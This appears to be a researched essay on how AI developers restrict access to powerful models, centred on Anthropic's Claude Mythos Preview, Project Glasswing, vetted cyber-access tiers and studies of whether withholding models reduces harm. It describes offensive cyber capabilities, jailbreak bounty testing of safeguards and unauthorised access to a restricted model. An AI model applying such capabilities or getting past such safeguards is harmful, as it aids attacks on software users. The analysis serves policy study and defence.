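By 2024 a developer could sell most of a model's abilities and withhold one. OpenAI's Voice Engine could imitate a person's voice from a 15-second recording. *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) reports that the company developed it in late 2022 and used it in ChatGPT from September 2023. Two months later OpenAI offered outside programmers six preset voices, based on recordings by professional actors, but did not let the public make new ones.

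In *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices*, published on 29 March 2024, OpenAI explained why it let only a few partners create synthetic voices. It feared impersonation, particularly in an election year, and urged banks to stop using customers' voices as a security check. Partners needed the speaker's explicit consent and had to tell listeners that the speech was AI-generated. OpenAI thought that any wide release should include ways to confirm that speakers had knowingly added their voices and to block voices too similar to those of prominent people.

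These conditions were more specific than those Google had set for Imagen. Doctors at Lifespan, a health system in Rhode Island, used Voice Engine to recreate the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumour. They took the sample from a video she had recorded for a school project. Because of the restriction, patients outside such pilot programmes had to wait or find another product. ElevenLabs and several other companies were already selling voice cloning, which also limited how much impersonation OpenAI could prevent on its own.

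OpenAI loosened the restriction, though no single announcement ended it. By 2026, its developer instructions explained how eligible customers could create a voice from one recording of a speaker and a second in which the speaker gave consent. OpenAI said it limited custom voices to these customers to ensure safe use, and told those interested to contact its sales team.

### Two decisions in 2025

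Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 to the public on 22 May 2025 with stricter safeguards than it had used for any earlier model. It was concerned that the model might help someone with basic technical training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model could do this, but it could no longer rule it out as it had for earlier models, and under its safety policy that was enough to apply the stricter safeguards. The company strengthened its protection of the model's weights against theft and used separate AI systems to block a narrow range of answers about such weapons.

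Anthropic acted before it had proof of danger, as Brundage had wanted developers to be willing to do. But this cost it fairly little, because it could still sell the model to everyone and refuse only a small share of requests.

OpenAI could not rely on such filters for the open-weight model it had announced that spring, because users could remove them. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the model twice, and his explanations are the only basis for treating the first delay as one for quality and the second as one for safety. In June he said that the researchers had achieved something unexpected that would be worth the wait. On 11 July he said that OpenAI needed more time for safety tests, and that weights "can't be pulled back" once they are out.

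Before publishing the model's weights, OpenAI trained the model further to be as capable as possible at dangerous tasks in biology and cybersecurity, to estimate what an abuser could make of it. The resulting version stayed below the level that the company's own rules classed as high risk, and OpenAI published the weights on 5 August. For GPT-2 in 2019, the company had not tested the worst version that others might build or compared it with a threshold set beforehand.

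### Safety and commerce

Restrictions on who could obtain model weights did not last long. LLaMA's weights leaked within days of Meta's release, and Stability AI soon chose to lift its own limits. Restrictions on how models could be used lasted longer. They stay in place when a competitor releases an open model, although users who dislike them can switch to that model.

Hosting a model also brings in money, so the clearest evidence of a safety motive comes from cases where a developer gave up sales. Google held Imagen back while start-ups won users with similar products, and OpenAI declined to sell custom voices widely when other companies were doing so. These cases are not conclusive, because a large company may also want to protect its reputation.

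In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, its training data and methods, and the amount of computing it had used, citing both competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time, though he expected that to change. OpenAI did publish a long account of GPT-4's risks, which Blumenthal and Hawley contrasted with the sparse information Meta had given about the risks of LLaMA. But Meta had told researchers how large its models were and what data it had trained them on.

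## How did Anthropic decide who could use Claude Mythos?

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic itself chose the first users, whereas OpenAI had let people join waiting lists for GPT-3 and DALL-E 2. Anthropic did not open a general application process for models of this kind until six months later.

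### What the model could do

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, and Anthropic attributed its hacking ability to its skill at coding and reasoning. In the weeks before the announcement, the company used it to find thousands of flaws that the software's developers did not know about. According to Anthropic, the model found nearly all of them without human guidance. It also wrote many exploits, which are working attacks that use a flaw.

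Anthropic described three findings in detail because the software's maintainers had already repaired them. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the system that runs most servers, to gain full control of a machine from an ordinary user's account. Outside experts could check these cases, but they mostly had to rely on the company's account of the flaws still awaiting repair.

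Anthropic gave two main reasons for not releasing the model. First, the company did not yet have safeguards that could reliably detect and block the most dangerous output, and it wanted to try new ones on a less capable model first. Second, it expected other developers, including some who might not be careful, to reach the same level soon, so it wanted defenders to start repairing software immediately. A draft announcement that leaked before the launch was blunter about the second reason. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* quotes its warning of a coming wave of models that could exploit flaws "in ways that far outpace the efforts of defenders".

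In its April announcement, Anthropic also wrote that such abilities were another reason for the United States and its allies to keep a decisive lead in AI. This argument bears more on who should get the model first than on whether to release it.

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested the model independently. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports results from two kinds of test. In the first, a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at the expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

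The second kind of test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. The institute estimated that a person would need 20 hours to do this. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Anthropic was already selling Opus 4.6 to the public, so anyone could use a model that typically got halfway through the attack. The model Anthropic withheld could sometimes complete the attack alone, an ability that would matter most to attackers who lacked the skill to continue from where Opus 4.6 stopped.

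The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones. It had no active defenders and none of the usual defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute had also given the model access to the network and told it to attack. It concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once someone had given it access, but the institute could not say how the model would do against well-defended ones. However, the model was still improving when it reached the test's computing limit, so an attacker with more computing power might have achieved more.

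Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, of an industrial control system, but it got stuck on the ordinary office-computer part, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. In May the institute tested a newer version of the model, which completed the company network simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial one in 3 of 10, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. These results strengthened the case for restricting the model, a month after Anthropic had decided to do so.

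### Who got in first

Anthropic gave out access through Project Glasswing, which had twelve named launch partners: Anthropic itself, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them in the announcement. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks by then, so Anthropic had made much of its selection before it announced the project.

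The announcement did not invite other companies to apply. The one exception was for people who maintain open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often look after. They could ask for access through a separate Anthropic programme. Carvao (2026), in *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, called the launch a departure from how developers had released their leading models until then.

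The partners paid little at first because Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, or about $2 million each if split equally among the first 50 or so organisations. Once the credits ran out, they would pay $25 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. It asked the partners in return to share what they learned with one another as far as they could, and it promised a public report within 90 days.

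Anthropic explained its selection only in general terms. In April it wrote that the partners' systems made up a very large share of the software that attackers could target. It was more specific on 2 June, when it added about 150 organisations. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a successful attack on any of the new partners' software could be catastrophic, and estimates that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new partner also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

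This is a sensible way to ration a scarce tool if the aim is to protect as many people as possible. A fix to the Linux kernel protects everyone who installs it, while a regional hospital that scans its own software mainly protects itself. On this reasoning, the hospital can do without the model as long as its suppliers have access and the hospital installs their updates.

The criterion is less helpful for choosing between similar candidates. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the named partners, and CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks compete with other security companies that were not on the list. Some of their competitors may have been among the additional members, which Anthropic did not name in either of its two announcements. It also did not explain in them how it had estimated the number of people at risk or ranked candidates, who had made the final choice, or whom it had turned down,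 so people who felt wrongly left out had no published standard to cite.

### Uninvited users and new partners

Some people gained access without Anthropic's approval. On 21 April, Bloomberg reported that a small group in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview since the day of the announcement. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Bloomberg's source supported the story with screenshots and a live demonstration, and said the group had not used the model for cybersecurity.

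The group seems to have broken in without needing a model like Mythos. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to Fortune (2026). The group guessed the model's online location from information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, a start-up that helps train AI models. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* adds that Anthropic had found no evidence that its core systems were affected.

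This was a less serious failure than the LLaMA leak of 2023, because the reports describe people using the model, not copying its weights. But a developer can only cut off users it knows about. Fortune reports that the group still had access when Bloomberg published its story, two weeks after the launch. By then Anthropic had given around 50 organisations and at least one contractor some form of access, and each was another route by which outsiders could reach the model. Every expansion of the programme would add more of these routes.

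The June expansion added 150 organisations, roughly quadrupling the total to about 200. The new members came from more than 15 countries, whereas all the named launch partners were American. They included companies in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, sectors the first group had barely covered. Many supplied software that other organisations and governments rely on. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access.

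Anthropic thought this was far too few. It wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, and that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months. It could not examine that many candidates privately in that time, so it needed either safeguards good enough for a public release or a way to check applicants in bulk. It introduced both over the following months.

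### One model with two sets of safeguards

On 9 June, Anthropic launched Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for the Glasswing partners. After this split, the company had to decide only who could use its best model for hacking and advanced biology, not who could use it at all. Anthropic told users whenever Fable's screening passed a request to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said Fable performed as well as Mythos in sessions where this did not happen. Anthropic charged the same for both models: $10 for every million tokens a user sent and $50 for every million the model produced, or 60% less than for Mythos Preview.

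The design depends on the screening being hard to fool. Anthropic offered rewards to outsiders who could find a universal jailbreak, a method that gets a model to answer forbidden requests of all kinds. They found none in more than 1,000 hours. But the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test, and Anthropic conceded that it was probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks entirely. It hoped to make them slow and expensive enough that it could catch people using them. To help with this, it began storing all traffic to models of this class for 30 days, including traffic from business customers who could previously insist that it store nothing.

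In June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models, and later allowed it to restore them.

Anthropic then narrowed the difference between the two versions. Its *Made with Fable 5.1*, published in September, reports that everyone could now use Fable to find software flaws, but not to write exploits for them. Five months earlier, the ability to find flaws had been half of Anthropic's case for withholding Mythos Preview from the public. Fable still passed several other tasks to weaker models, including penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to test its defenses.

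Anthropic also shared the results of Mythos without giving users direct access to the model. From August, business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their code through a product called Claude Security. They received a list of flaws and suggested repairs, but could not ask the model for anything else. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the riskiest behaviour occurs when users can steer a model directly.

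The company was more cautious about biology. In its tests, Mythos-class models were better than specialised ones at predicting how a genetic change would affect the outer shell of a virus used to deliver gene therapies, without any training for the task. Anthropic feared that the same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus, so Fable at first passed most biology requests to Opus 4.8. By September the screening interrupted harmless questions about medicine and elementary biology 85% less often, but it still diverted professional research.

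### How applicants get access

In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the terms of the three tiers:

| Tier | Who may apply | Work it allows | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Investigating attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | No default limit | Two days |
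| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Up to 75 | Two weeks, but running late |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Up to 25 | None |

Individuals prove who they are with a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. Organisations give their registration details and confirm that they follow certain security practices. Red Team applicants must also show evidence of competence. For example, a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers and show a document from recent work. Anthropic reviews Specialized Access applications together with the US government. Existing Glasswing members moved into the Specialized Access tier without a new review for the models they already used, so the private choices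 made in April and June still affect who has access.

Some uses remain forbidden in every tier, including extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data. Companies also need separate approval for each service they want to offer to customers.

What the model will do depends heavily on the user's access tier. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 5.5 made 50 attempts at multistage cyber operations. Without verified access, the safeguards blocked every attempt at the first request. With Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34. So for this kind of work, vetting the applicant replaces most of the automatic blocking, and Anthropic relies on monitoring to catch an approved user who turns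 to crime. Anthropic admits that Defense Access still interrupts legitimate defensive work, but the test does not show how often.

Life scientists apply through a separate programme that Anthropic developed with the US government. It lifts some biology restrictions for professional research but leaves the other safeguards in place. The first participants had joined by late August. In September, only US organisations could use Mythos 5.1. By November, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* invited life-science researchers to apply but did not list the evidence they would need.

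### OpenAI's vetted access

OpenAI started vetting security users before Glasswing existed. It announced Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026, alongside the first model it rated a "high" cybersecurity risk, according to Machine Herald's *OpenAI Introduces Trusted Access for Cyber, Gates Its Most Capable Security Model* (2026).

By May the programme had three levels of access. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates them with a flaw that was already public. At the first level, GPT-5.5 refused to write an exploit for the flaw. At the second, for verified defenders, it wrote one for use in a test environment but refused to run it against a live target. Safeguards at this level still blocked password theft, malware deployment and attacks on other people's systems. At the third, OpenAI offered a smaller group GPT-5.5-Cyber, which wrote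 the exploit and ran it against a live target. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less, and did not expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

OpenAI now runs this access under the name Daybreak, with two tiers. Individual adults can apply for Daybreak Blue, but only organisations can apply for Daybreak Red. The most specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, needs further approval. As of November 2026, Blue did not loosen the safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra. An independent researcher could therefore get Anthropic's strongest security model with somewhat fewer restrictions, but could not normally get equivalent access from OpenAI.

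OpenAI reviews the applications itself. It considers the applicant's identity, the intended use, the risk and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. The last factor leaves it a good deal of discretion. It also warns that buying its products does not guarantee approval. Anthropic likewise reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Applicants it rejects can reapply after seven days, but it also decides the new application.

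## Does holding a model back reduce harm?

Nobody can observe what attackers would have done if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April 2026. Researchers have modelled the race between people who exploit software flaws and people who repair them, and measured what changed at the companies that got Mythos Preview early. The modelling gives good reason to expect that a head start for defenders reduces harm. The measurements show that these companies disclosed many more flaws, but so far they don't show that the companies suffered fewer attacks.

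### The race in numbers

Landolt and colleagues analyse a game with one or more software flaws that lasts 48 rounds, each representing a week. The developer first chooses between a public release, a head start for defenders, and an embargo that keeps the model from both attackers and defenders.

In every round, each side attempts one step. The attacker needs two successful steps to have an exploit, and can then attack in every remaining round. The defender needs four to ship a patch. Users then take about nine more weeks to install the patch, during which an attacker can study it to find the flaw it repairs.

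Each attempt's chance of success depends on which model the player has. A step that succeeds with probability k per round takes 1/k rounds on average, so a step with a one-in-four chance takes four. The expected time for consecutive steps is the sum of their 1/k values.

Landolt and colleagues put Mythos Preview's success rates at 0.31 for finding a flaw, 0.26 for writing an exploit, 0.31 for writing a patch and 0.37 for testing it. Shipping takes one round and always succeeds. If both sides have the model, their expected times are:

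- Attacker: 1/0.31 + 1/0.26 = about 7.1 rounds
- Defender: 1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 + 1 = about 10.2 rounds

The attacker therefore has an exploit about three weeks before the defender ships a patch. If only the defender has Mythos Preview and the attacker still uses Claude Opus 4.6, the attacker's success rates are 0.22 and 0.14. The attacker then needs 1/0.22 + 1/0.14, or about 11.7 rounds, and the defender finishes about a week and a half before the attacker.

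These are averages, and any single race depends heavily on luck. The last column below shows the chance, calculated from the same rates, that the defender ships a patch for a single flaw before the attacker has an exploit.

| Who has Mythos Preview | Attacker's expected rounds | Defender's expected rounds | Chance that the patch comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both (public release) | 7.1 | 10.2 | 25% |
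| Neither (embargo) | 11.7 | 13.2 | 38% |
| Defender only (head start) | 11.7 | 10.2 | 49% |

The head start from an embargo roughly doubles the defender's chances compared with a public release, but the defender still wins only about half of the races. The embargo does better because, on these estimates, Mythos Preview improved more at writing exploits than at writing or testing patches.

The full game also counts the damage done while users install the patch and the loss from making the public wait for the model. With two flaws, the developer does best to give defenders a 24-week head start. Compared with an immediate public release, this cuts the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27 and spares the defender about as much damage as three and a half weeks of attacks on an unpatched flaw. With one flaw, the best head start is 12 weeks.

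The success rates are estimates that five simulated security experts, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, made from published test results. When the researchers varied the estimates to reflect the experts' disagreements, a head start was still the best choice for Mythos Preview in 95% of runs. This suggests that small errors in the estimates would rarely change the result, but the simulated experts may share the same mistakes because they all run on the same model.

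The best length for the head start is much less certain than the case for having one. It depends on how much is lost with each week of delay, and the researchers had to choose that figure because no public data exist. They also assume that the attacker cannot get a comparable model from anyone else before the head start ends.

### What changed at the companies with access

In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) tested part of this reasoning on real companies. A disclosed software flaw usually gets an entry in an international catalogue, with a date, the company affected, a severity rating and often the finder's name. Mosk collected about 177,000 records of flaws published between January 2024 and October 2026, including some from a Chinese national database.

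The firms with access were IBM, which joined in May, and the twelve launch partners of Project Glasswing. Mosk compared them mainly with 267 Chinese firms. Anthropic had barred Chinese-controlled companies from all its models since September 2025, so none of them could join later and weaken the comparison. Many of the Chinese firms also make products similar to those of the firms with access, such as phones, routers and operating systems.

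Mosk measured how each group's disclosures changed between the six months before the launch and the six months after. If disclosures would otherwise have grown at the same rate in both groups, any extra growth among the firms with access is the effect of having the model.

On this measure, access increased disclosures by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms, or about 36 extra flaws per firm each month on top of an earlier average of 29. The rise was largest for flaws that could do the most damage. It also included flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as missing permission checks, so it was not limited to the kind AI finds most easily.

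Two further results suggest that Mythos Preview was responsible. Flaws credited to the companies' own staff rose from about 4 to 32 per company each month. Mosk also repeated the analysis as if the launch had happened a year earlier and found no effect.

However, the size of the effect depends on the comparison group. Measured against 26 large companies outside China, the increase was only about 40%, and the estimate was less certain. Timing may explain part of the difference. This comparison had to stop in May, before some of those companies could have gained access, and the effect in the main comparison was also smaller in the first two months. The Chinese firms also differ from the Glasswing firms in that they are smaller, have to report flaws to a government ministry within two days, and have their own AI tools. Mosk found no sign that China changed its disclosure rules or practice around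 the launch.

### Did attacks fall?

Finding more flaws reduces harm only if attackers would otherwise have used them. Disclosing flaws also carries a risk, because attackers learn about them before many users have patched them.

Before the launch, attackers exploited about 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of disclosure. After the launch, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds, relative to the Chinese firms. However, Mosk found that the number of exploited flaws did not change. Of the firms' flaws disclosed each month, attackers exploited about 6.5 within three months, both before and after the launch.

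The share fell because the total grew. If attackers use 2 of 100 disclosed flaws, and companies then disclose another 100 that attackers ignore, the share halves but the damage stays the same. Mosk calls the fall in the share "suggestive rather than established". The counts are also too small to rule out a moderate rise or fall in attacks on these firms, though they do rule out a doubling.

The result eases the worry about disclosure, since attackers do not seem to have exploited the additional flaws in the first few months, but it does not show that early access prevented attacks. Prevention should eventually reduce the number of zero-days, which are flaws that attackers are already using when the public learns of them. That number did not change either, but it could still fall later, because attackers had probably prepared most of the zero-days they used in mid-2026 before anyone had access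 to Mythos Preview.

Fixing flaws may have become the slowest part of the work. Anthropic said its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, most of them still undisclosed, whereas Mosk's estimate amounts to only about 470 extra disclosures a month across the 13 firms. In Landolt and colleagues' game, the speed of writing and testing patches also affects the outcome more than the speed of finding flaws. The Glasswing firms repaired flaws reported through one large disclosure programme as quickly as before, and Linux distributions passed on fixes as quickly as before, but these figures cover only flaws that have been fixed and disclosed.

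Early access also changed where outside researchers looked. Many independent researchers earn a reward for each valid flaw they report in large companies' software. They did not have Mythos Preview and now competed with company teams that did. According to Mosk, a researcher who had previously worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there than one who had never worked on it, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other companies outside China.

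These researchers kept looking for flaws, so some of the benefit seems to have spread to companies without access. But the 57% decline overstates the practical change, because most researchers find few flaws. Among those who had worked mostly on Glasswing code, the decline was about one report per researcher every two years. Part of it may also have begun before the launch. Newcomers more than made up for the decline, and total outside reports to the Glasswing firms roughly tripled.

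All of Mosk's comparisons cover what defenders did with the model while Anthropic was withholding it from the public, so they cannot show how much damage attackers would have done with it after a public release.

### Could attackers have managed without it?

Withholding Mythos Preview would protect nobody if attackers could get the same results from models that anyone can download. Stanislav Fort argued in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, within days of the announcement, that much of the model's ability was already widely available. Fort founded AISLE, which sells a competing AI system for finding and repairing flaws.

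AISLE gave eight small or cheap models, most of them open-weight, only the relevant code from two of the flaws that Anthropic had publicised. All eight identified the first flaw, in the operating system FreeBSD, including a model that used only 3.6 billion of its weights at a time and cost 11 cents per million tokens. The second, the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw, is much subtler. One open-weight model identified the whole problem, another identified part of it, and a third classified the code as secure.

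These models had an easier task than Mythos Preview. An operating system has a huge number of functions, and most of the difficulty is working out which ones deserve attention. AISLE's models received the right function and, for the OpenBSD flaw, a hint about what to consider. Fort accepts that the results are an upper limit on what the models would find alone. He replies that a well-designed system narrows the search before it queries a model, and that cheap models can make up for weaker reasoning by checking far more code.

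That reply holds only if the models can also recognise safe code. After AISLE published its results, a reader named Chase Brower gave one of the models the repaired FreeBSD function, and it still reported a flaw. AISLE then ran a larger test, with three attempts per model on each version. Three of the models reported a flaw every time in both the broken and the repaired code, so their answers did not distinguish the two. Only one model was right in every attempt. On a project with 10,000 functions, a tool that flags most of them leaves people with almost as much to read as before. Fort takes this as more evidence that the surrounding system matters, because that system has to filter out the false alarms.

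In a test closer to a real search, the security company Semgrep gave models including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 the files that contained the two flaws and asked them to find vulnerabilities. None identified either flaw, and they mostly failed even when Semgrep pointed them to the right function.

Mythos Preview has had mixed results on real projects. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used download tool curl, reported that it found only one minor flaw in curl, although other AI tools had already searched the code thoroughly. Landolt and colleagues report that Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser, roughly ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6.

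AISLE asked its models to describe how an exploit might work, but did not test whether they could build one. Several gave plausible answers, but none suggested the method Mythos Preview had used on FreeBSD, which was to split an oversized attack across 15 separate requests. Fort agrees that this kind of engineering may be Mythos Preview's real advantage, but argues that defenders seldom need it. That is a good reason for defenders to start work with cheaper models, but not for releasing Mythos Preview to everyone, because attackers do need working exploits.

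ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in turning known flaws into working attacks. Mosk cites US government results in which Mythos Preview scored 57.2, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 40.7, and GLM-5.2, a leading Chinese open-weight model, scored 21.4.

### Is the danger in the model or the system?

Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) take Fort's point about systems further in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*. They argue that the ability to attack software comes from a model together with its scaffold, the programs that choose what the model looks at, run its suggestions and check the results. If so, a government or company that restricts only the model controls only part of what makes an attacker dangerous.

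To show this, they planted nine flaws in a small program and searched for them with copies of a model with only 1.2 billion weights. With a full scaffold, the system found all nine in about four minutes on a laptop. The researchers then removed the handmade parts, which included pattern-matching rules and inputs designed to crash the program. Without them, the model triggered none of the flaws and identified the correct lines of code for only two.

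The experiment is good evidence that a test score can reflect the scaffold more than the model, but weaker evidence that restricting models is futile. Conventional software tools did nearly all the work, and the researchers had repeatedly adjusted the scaffold to find these nine flaws. They also never tried a larger model, so they do not claim that systems matter more than models.

AgentFlow, a separate project they describe, casts more doubt on whether withholding a model reduces harm. It used software to improve the scaffold automatically. Running an open-weight model on 192 graphics processors for a week, it found ten previously unknown flaws in a widely used web browser, including two that would let an attacker escape the browser's protections. A well-funded group could therefore find serious security flaws without Mythos Preview.

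Even a modest improvement in an attacker's scaffold could cancel a defender's head start. In the worked example, the attacker using Opus 4.6 has a 0.14 chance per round of writing an exploit. If a better scaffold raised that to 0.18, the attacker would on average be ready as soon as the defender shipped the patch, which would eliminate a lead of a week and a half. Defenders can improve their scaffolds too.

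One defence of restrictions is that most attackers lack the skill to build good scaffolds, so denying them the best model still stops them. Riegler and colleagues answer that policy on AI hacking mainly targets states and organised criminals, who have that skill, and that anyone can copy a scaffold once its maker publishes it. Their argument is persuasive about the most capable groups. But less skilled attackers also do harm, and keeping a model from them for some months has value even if it barely affects a foreign intelligence service.

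The disagreement is narrower than the paper's title suggests, because Riegler and colleagues accept that restrictions gain time and call them necessary but insufficient. They also concede that their argument supports caution. A developer that cannot predict what its model will be able to do once others build better scaffolds for it has a reason to limit access until it knows more.

### How long does a head start last?

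How much holding a model back reduces harm depends on whether attackers are waiting for another company's hosted model or for one they can download. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 caught up with Anthropic's Mythos Preview on some tests within weeks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published results for GPT-5.5 on 30 April, 23 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Riegler and colleagues note that GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on a set of expert-level tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview, and completed AISI's 32-step simulated attack in 2 of 10 attempts. In a later round of tests, it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, half as often as a newer version of Mythos Preview, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026).

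This did not end the defenders' head start, because an attacker first had to get round GPT-5.5's safeguards or pass OpenAI's vetting. Open-weight models are a greater threat to that head start because they have no such lasting barriers.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimated that the best Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI calculated the lag by finding an older closed model with similar results and comparing the release dates. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a simulated attack on a company, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI gives the second result less weight because it comes from fewer tests.

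Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, soon overtook GLM-5.2. AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested it jointly, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put it significantly below the newest closed models. TechInformed reports that the model still completed the 32-step attack in one of ten attempts. According to The Decoder, its safeguards did not block the testers from using it to write exploits or attack systems.

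Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, which it had planned to do by 27 July. If it met that date, then within four months of the Mythos announcement anyone could download a model that could occasionally complete the same simulated attack. Kimi K3 was still far behind the leading US models at writing exploits, so a head start can end sooner for one ability than for another.

The latest estimate comes from the research group Epoch AI. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier on an index that combines several hacking tests. Epoch AI puts the average lag in general ability since January 2026 at only four months. Open-weight models may therefore lag further in hacking than in general ability, although the two figures cover different models and use different scales.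 The hacking estimate is at the upper end of AISI's range, so there is no clear evidence that the gap has continued to shrink since July.

These figures describe averages or particular models, and they may not hold for a sudden advance. AISI warned that its estimate could not predict how soon open-weight models would match the unusually large improvements in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A lag of about six months would be about as long as GPT-2's.

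### When is a head start worth having?

A head start is most useful if defenders can finish repairs before attackers get a similar model. Landolt and colleagues estimate that a defender with Mythos Preview needs about 10 weeks to ship a patch for a single flaw, and that users need another 9 to install it. The total of 19 weeks is slightly longer than the shortest estimate of the open-weight lag, about 17 weeks, and well short of the longest, about 30. An organisation that patches promptly has just enough time, but a hospital that updates its machines once a year would get little protection.

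Users who are slow to install patches can be worse off for a while, because a patch reveals the flaw it repairs. In some versions of the game, attackers get more than half of their exploits by studying patches. Installing patches faster would therefore protect many of these users better than delaying the model's public release for longer.

Holding a model back reduces harm more when a few defenders can protect many people, and when the model helps attackers more than defenders. The case for withholding a model would be much weaker, for example, if it mainly helped defenders test patches faster.

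The argument for giving defenders early access to a model does not carry over easily from software security to other dangers. Software companies can repair a flaw and quickly send the fix to millions of machines, but nobody can protect a population against a new virus that fast. Early access may help approved biologists prepare, but it will not remove the danger before others get a similar model. A developer worried that its model could help people make biological weapons therefore has to rely more on lasting safeguards than on a few months' delay.

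The head start shrinks if attackers get similar abilities sooner, for example through a competitor's release, a better scaffold or unauthorised access like that to Mythos Preview in April. Developers may also shorten it themselves. Landolt and colleagues point out that a company weighs its own losses from waiting, so it may choose a shorter head start than would be best for everyone.

Progress in AI also shortens the period in which holding a model back is useful. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks AI could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend. On 1 December, AISI announced that two newer OpenAI models, with the models' safeguards switched off, had broken into a much better protected simulated network in every completed run. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) notes that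 this network had no deliberately planted way in, unlike the one Mythos Preview had completed in April.

A flaw that someone repaired with Mythos Preview stays repaired whatever models attackers use later. But newer models are likely to find flaws it missed, so defenders would need another head start with each large advance. Many are still fixing the flaws from the last advance.

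## What did open-science critics object to, and how were they answered?

AI researchers routinely shared code and models when OpenAI held back GPT-2. Critics of that decision and later ones have made four main objections. They argue that withholding a model prevents other scientists from reproducing the results, and that defenders need the model as much as attackers do. They also argue that secrecy hardly slows anyone with money, and that control over access gives a few companies too much power.

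### Zhang and Zelikman on GPT-2

In 2019, two Stanford researchers debated the decision in The Gradient, an online magazine about AI. Hugh Zhang, one of its editors, asked OpenAI to publish the full model in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*. Eric Zelikman, a student, defended the company in *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*.

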